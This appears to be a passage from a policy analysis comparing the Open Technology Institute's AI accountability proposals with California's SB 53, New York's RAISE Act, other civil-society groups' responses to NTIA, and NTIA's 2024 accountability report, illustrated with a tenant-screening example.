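Trivedi and Meysenburg favor openness, but they accept that publishing weights alone gives too little transparency and that openness cannot by itself "solve the problem of oversight and scrutiny". They therefore want one baseline of requirements for all foundation models. They argue that a developer's duties should not depend on whether a model is called "open", because people disagree about what counts as open.

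This uniformity is hard to reconcile with their concession that open image models have contributed measurably to the spread of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. They advise against heavier burdens for particular types of open model, yet an extra duty on the developers of these image models would be the sort of targeted response to marginal risk that they recommend elsewhere.

Trivedi and Meysenburg also call computing power an "imperfect proxy" for risk. A fixed threshold misses models that reach the same ability with less computation. Malicious developers can see from it how to avoid scrutiny, and malicious users can look for a powerful model just under the threshold, which may have weaker safeguards. They would define risk by effects instead. That is better in principle but harder to administer, because a developer knows before release how much computation it used, while many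 effects appear only afterwards.

They then write that "it may be premature to take highly prescriptive regulatory approaches to foundation models", but in the same comments they say that the United States should at least adopt rules requiring "meaningful transparency and accountability" from all foundation models, and that policymakers should not wait indefinitely. These positions are compatible, because a law can compel a developer to reveal its data sources without prescribing how it trains a model. OTI could also think it too early to dictate the design of general-purpose models while wanting strict duties for software that decides who gets a flat. A year earlier, Morar had favoured legislation on assessments, audits and transparency, with additional safeguards for high-risk systems.

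A sceptic could reply that their baseline contains very little. Trivedi and Meysenburg want information about model inputs and downstream effects, but they don't specify what a developer must publish, who would check it or what the penalty for lying would be. Their emphasis on marginal risk also puts much of the burden of proof on regulators, although developers hold much of the evidence and may not release it unless the law requires it. On 30 July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not warrant restrictions on open-weight models. Trivedi kept the emphasis on marginal risk that day in the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), where he welcomed NTIA's focus on it and called rigorous collection of evidence one of the right starting points for policy.

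The two positions are compatible, since restricting the release of weights is a much heavier intervention than requiring a developer to publish information. But the sceptic is right that the baseline lacks detail. Unless it specifies the disclosures and who enforces them, it would be hard to find a developer in breach.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two states have since passed laws with more definite duties. The table compares these duties with the March 2024 proposal, drawing mainly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

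| | Trivedi and Meysenburg's baseline | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All foundation models | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Large frontier developers |
| Main publication | Information about model inputs and downstream effects | Safety frameworks | Safety frameworks |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | None proposed | 15 days | 72 hours |
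| Start | Never enacted | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's legislature used the same computing threshold when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and later amendments added a $500 million revenue test.

SB 53 therefore does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it is, which is the weakness Trivedi and Meysenburg described. The coalition had objected to proxies based "solely" on computing power. Adding revenue technically meets that objection, but a company's revenue doesn't measure what its model can do. The thresholds do exempt small developers, whom OTI wanted to protect, and they are the same for open and closed models.

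The laws also require different information. Safety frameworks cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as risks of a single incident contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These duties are enforceable, with fines in New York of up to $1 million for a first violation. But the refused tenant would learn nothing about her case from a safety framework. The company that scored her is probably too small to have to publish one, and under SB 53 only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

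## How OTI's position compares with other civil-society positions

Most of the advocacy groups that answered NTIA's 2023 inquiry agreed with OTI that some accountability measures should be mandatory. They disagreed about what should trigger a requirement, who should examine a system, how much the public should see, and what should happen when a system causes harm.

Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of automation, details its position in *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), and EPIC, a Washington privacy group, does the same in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023). NTIA's final report on the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), quotes many of the other groups, including CDT (the Center for Democracy & Technology), Consumer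 Reports, the consumer group Public Knowledge, and GovAI, a British research centre that studies the governance of advanced AI. Its principal author, Ellen Goodman, had also co-written the paper on audit-washing. On the other side, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) argued for market accountability, and the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy think tank, wanted regulators to leave developers largely alone.

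### Five questions

OTI's entries below come from its 2021 letter to NIST, Singh's undated brief and Morar's comments on privacy and civil rights. The privacy comments are a reasonable substitute, since other groups treated the privacy and AI accountability inquiries as connected. For example, the Leadership Conference's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023) builds on that civil rights coalition's answer to the privacy inquiry. A blank means only that no known document answers the question.

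| | Are duties compulsory? | Who evaluates? | What triggers a duty? | What may the public see? | What remedy or ban follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTI | Yes, for high-risk systems (2021) | Mainly developers (2021); outside examiners for platforms (Singh) | Release of a high-risk system, then continuous checks (2021) | Intended uses, known dangers and a basic explanation (2021) | A bad result could stop a release (2021); people could sue over privacy violations (2023) |
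| Data & Society | Yes | Developers and independent auditors, with public involvement | Specified events, such as building a model into a product | Audit and assessment documents | An agency could require changes; people could go to court |
| EPIC | Yes | The company, plus independent evaluators | Commercial use of personal data or automated decisions | Evaluation results, whenever possible | |
| CDT | Disclosure, in some higher-risk settings | | Both release and later use | Different information for different readers | Liability for breaking legal standards |
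| Public Knowledge | | | | | Clearer liability |
| GovAI | Yes, for foundation models | Third parties | Release, with audits before and after | Datasheets on training data | |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | No | Companies, or auditors they choose | Customer demand | What companies choose to publish | Lost customers, and existing law |

### What should trigger a duty

OTI would apply its strictest duties to high-risk systems, a term its letter defined circularly. Data & Society advised policymakers to start from the existing rules in each sector, such as health care or finance, rather than from a definition of risk, and to name the events that would require an assessment. One precedent it used was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study when, for instance, a proposed development receives federal money. For AI, the event could be a company integrating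 a model into a product with a particular use.

Under that rule, the tenant-screening company would have to carry out an assessment when it first applied its matching software to rental records, even if nobody had classed screening as high-risk. Establishing that an event happened is usually easier than agreeing on a level of risk. But companies can complete a privacy impact assessment at any point before launch, and critics worry that the results arrive too late to change the design. OTI's demand for testing before deployment has the same weakness, because a company could test a finished product the week before its release.

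NTIA preferred tiers of risk. Its administrator, Alan Davidson, told reporters that high risk would look different in each sector, according to Axios. Goodman describes a way to make the tiers less circular. The White House budget office's draft guidance for federal agencies listed categories of AI that it presumed to affect rights or safety, and allowed exemptions depending on context. A similar list for private companies would leave an employer or landlord less room to decide that the rules don't apply. The main problem with New York City's hiring law was that it left employers that room.

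The groups also disagreed about whose conduct should trigger a duty. OTI's letter deals mainly with developers. The Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on operators, the organisations that use an algorithm, because they make the most important decisions about its effects on society. CDT's standards for hiring tools give developers and deployers separate responsibilities, and it wanted deployers and the public to receive different information.

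The example of the refused flat supports CDT's approach. The landlord chose the cut-off, but he could hardly have discovered that the software matched people by name alone. Goodman also concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable, and that developers should tell deployers what a system is for while deployers report back on what it did.

### Who examines the system, and who pays

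OTI wanted better training and credentials for outside examiners, while Data & Society and CDT worried more about who would pay them. CDT warned that companies may be reluctant to hire auditors who do rigorous work. Data & Society thought even formally independent auditors could come to depend on a good reputation with industry, and suggested pooling resources or finding other funding. These funding arrangements would address the question of auditors' conflicts of interest, which Singh left open.

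Data & Society similarly warned that a regulator that deals only with developers may end up relying on them to define and measure the harm, so it wanted the agency to require consultation with people the system might affect. The same danger arises in OTI's plan to have NIST publish indicators of when a system may go ahead. Goodman points out that technical standards can describe how to measure a risk without specifying how much of it is acceptable. CDT noted that a standard for auditing bias may have to specify how much a system's performance can vary by race or sex, which is a political decision. Outsiders would also find it hard to take part. NTIA calculated that it would cost more than $1,700 to read the technical standards that respondents had cited.

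GovAI proposed compulsory outside audits of foundation models and of their developers' governance, before and after deployment. OTI's documents contain no such proposal, and GovAI's is closer to Illinois's SB 315 than to anything in Singh's work. GovAI also observed that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. Goodman acknowledges that this shortage creates a dilemma, because strict independence rules make auditors scarcer still, while looser rules make their audits less reliable.

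Consumer Reports said that what researchers can test depends on what they can see. A system's inputs and outputs may be enough to detect discrimination, but Goodman reports that some respondents wanted auditors to have much deeper access to look for dangerous capabilities. GovAI suggested giving researchers different levels of access based on how much the developer could trust them.

Access to racial data is harder to arrange, because OTI didn't want companies to ask for it or auditors to guess it. Goodman cites a British government body that recommended intermediaries for demographic data. If an intermediary held the data, an auditor could check for disparities without the screening company keeping a record of each applicant's race. But applicants would have to trust the intermediary, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law to bind it.

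### What the public may see

Data & Society argued that people can't protect themselves from systems they have no "statutory right to inspect" or change, and that the government must secure those rights. It wanted the law to specify who could read impact reports, supporting evidence and procedural records. Without such a law, it expected companies to withhold assessments that made them look bad. Singh also wanted platforms to share evaluation findings, but OTI's letter asked developers for much less.

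EPIC was more specific about what an impact assessment should contain. The company would list its sources of personal data and who receives it, explain why it needs the data, and record any alternatives it had seriously considered and why it rejected them. In tenant screening, for example, a company that had considered requiring a date of birth and decided against it would have to record its reasons, which might later help a tenant prove that the company knew the danger of not requiring one.

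EPIC also compared five existing or proposed assessment frameworks on 15 points. All five cover a system's purpose, costs and benefits, effects on rights, and testing for bias. They differ more on outside involvement. Only two, a Washington State bill and Canada's assessment tool, provide for publishing the assessment itself, and both concern government systems. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which never passed, would have required only partial disclosure of summary reports. None of the five would have let the refused tenant read a private screening company's full assessment.

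BSA, the software industry's trade association, told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. This is a plausible argument against publication, since impact assessments depend on the company's candour. The best compromise may be for the company to give a regulator the full assessment and publish part of it. Data & Society's proposal would allow this, although the public would then depend on the regulator to notice what the published part left out.

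### Remedies and the burden of proof

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), like *Against AI Half Measures*, calls for clear legal standards, and adds that remedies must be enforceable. Public Knowledge focused on uncertainty about who is liable when AI causes harm. It thought clearer rules would help victims, and would also help new companies and academic researchers understand their responsibilities. Liability is therefore partly a competition issue, since a large company can withstand more legal uncertainty than a small one.

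CDT said liability compensates people and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. It thought the main obstacle under existing civil rights and consumer law was showing that the law covers AI developers at all. For example, a tenant could have a strong case on the facts and still lose because the screening company was neither her landlord nor her lender.

OTI's position on lawsuits is weaker than these because Morar suggested an intent requirement as one option. Senator Dick Durbin warned in his own comment to NTIA that such requirements could let users of automated systems escape laws that would otherwise apply to them.

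The deepest disagreement is over whether companies should have to prove that their products are not harmful. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework published in August 2023 by EPIC, Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute, would require them to. OTI's 2021 letter leans toward this approach, while Trivedi and Meysenburg's emphasis on marginal risk leans away from it.

OTI could consistently hold both views if the burden of proof depended on the use. A screening company knows what its product is for and can test it for that purpose. The developer of an open model cannot test everything that others may later do with it, so a strict requirement to prove the model harmless might prevent any release. The zero-trust groups could reply that the developer chose to release the model and should bear the uncertainty. OTI's documents don't fully answer this objection.

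### The case for markets and existing law

The Center for Growth and Opportunity pointed out that companies already publish information, obtain certifications and commission outside audits to win customers. It regarded these voluntary measures as a form of accountability and stressed that AI covers too many technologies to treat as one thing. Other respondents, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also thought voluntary commitments would be enough.

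There is good evidence for OTI's claim that existing accountability mechanisms apply to AI, including three actions that needed no new AI law. Goodman reports that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy algorithms they built with unlawfully obtained data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said that lenders must still explain a refusal of credit when an algorithm is involved. A Fair Housing Act settlement required Facebook to change how its system delivers ads.

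They are all examples of public enforcement, however, so they are weaker evidence for relying on markets. Market pressure works best when the customer is the one harmed by a bad product. In tenant screening, the customer is the landlord, who loses little by refusing a reliable applicant if another is waiting, and so has little reason to pay for more accurate records. This looks like the sort of market failure that the Center for Growth and Opportunity wanted NTIA to identify, though it would justify rules for screening rather than for all AI. The Center for American Progress (2023), a progressive think tank, made a related point, arguing that assessments must affect what developers "care about most".

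Cost is a more serious objection to compulsory audits. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group, another respondent, replied that audits cost little compared with developing the system. Both could be right, because a sum that hardly matters to a frontier developer could ruin a start-up. The start-up group Engine warned that compulsory certification or licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. OTI requested that NIST help smaller developers with oversight costs. This help would ease the problem, but it would need funding.

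### NTIA's report of March 2024

Goodman presents accountability as a chain that runs from information to evaluation to consequences. Evaluators use documentation and access to determine what to test, and their results give regulators, courts and customers grounds to act. Suppose the screening company advertises that it almost never confuses two people. An auditor could use its documentation to test this, and the Federal Trade Commission could act if the claim proved false.

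Goodman notes that audits of specific claims are well suited to yes-or-no findings and that consumer protection law often provides a remedy. But these audits would test little if a company made few claims, so the report also allows for audits against independent criteria.

The report makes eight recommendations to the federal government:

| Recommendation | Nearest OTI proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | Guidance on who may audit, and how (Singh) |
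| 2. Improve standard disclosures | Plain accounts for users and technical detail for researchers (2023) |
| 3. Recommend how liability rules should apply to AI, and add to them if needed | Software-security liability that doesn't discourage open development (2024) |
| 4. Invest in evaluators, datasets, computing power and access tools | Training and credentials for independent examiners (Singh) |
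| 5. Fund research on testing and on tracing the origin of content | |
| 6. Require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed | Required testing before deployment (2021) |
| 7. Strengthen the government's ability to deal with risks that cross sectors | |
| 8. Require government suppliers and grantees to adopt sound AI practices | |

The sixth recommendation would require evaluation of high-risk systems only "in some circumstances", which is weaker than the headlines about mandatory audits suggested. The seventh includes national registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. A registry could have helped New York City find employers that use hiring tools, though it would also have needed penalties for those that failed to register. The third recommendation leaves the main questions about redress open, and Goodman treats the design of AI liability as largely outside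 the report's scope.

These similarities are not evidence that OTI influenced NTIA. The report's chapters on information and evaluation cite Data & Society, CDT and GovAI many times, but not OTI. Even the proposal for AI "nutrition labels", which resembles the broadband label that OTI proposed in 2009, is modeled on food labels and a design by the software company Twilio. Davidson led OTI before he led NTIA, so he may have brought some ideas with him, but no known document shows that he did.

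The report also supports OTI's view that the country needs a comprehensive privacy law. More than 90% of the organisations that commented said that privacy and data protection mattered to AI accountability, but organisations differed on what a federal law should do. The wireless industry association CTIA wanted it to end the "fragmentation" of the current rules, while the signatories of OTI's 2019 letter wanted states to remain free to pass stricter ones.

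### After the change of course in 2025

NTIA's recommendations relied partly on work required by President Biden's October 2023 executive order, including standards for testing AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and issued another, titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. When his administration asked for comments on an AI Action Plan, New America's technology and democracy programs responded in March that people will not adopt AI without trust, and that trust depends on making systems "safe, effective, and fair". They also placed fairness, openness and democratic values at the core of American competitiveness.

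This gives a government interested in growth a reason to want much of what OTI asked for in 2021, when OTI argued mainly from rights and harm. The argument is institutional and shouldn't be attributed to Trivedi personally. It also covers fewer people. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, which gives the company a reason to improve it. Tenants can't refuse a landlord's screening software in the same way, and landlords can adopt it without their trust, so the case for letting tenants challenge the results still has to rest on their rights.
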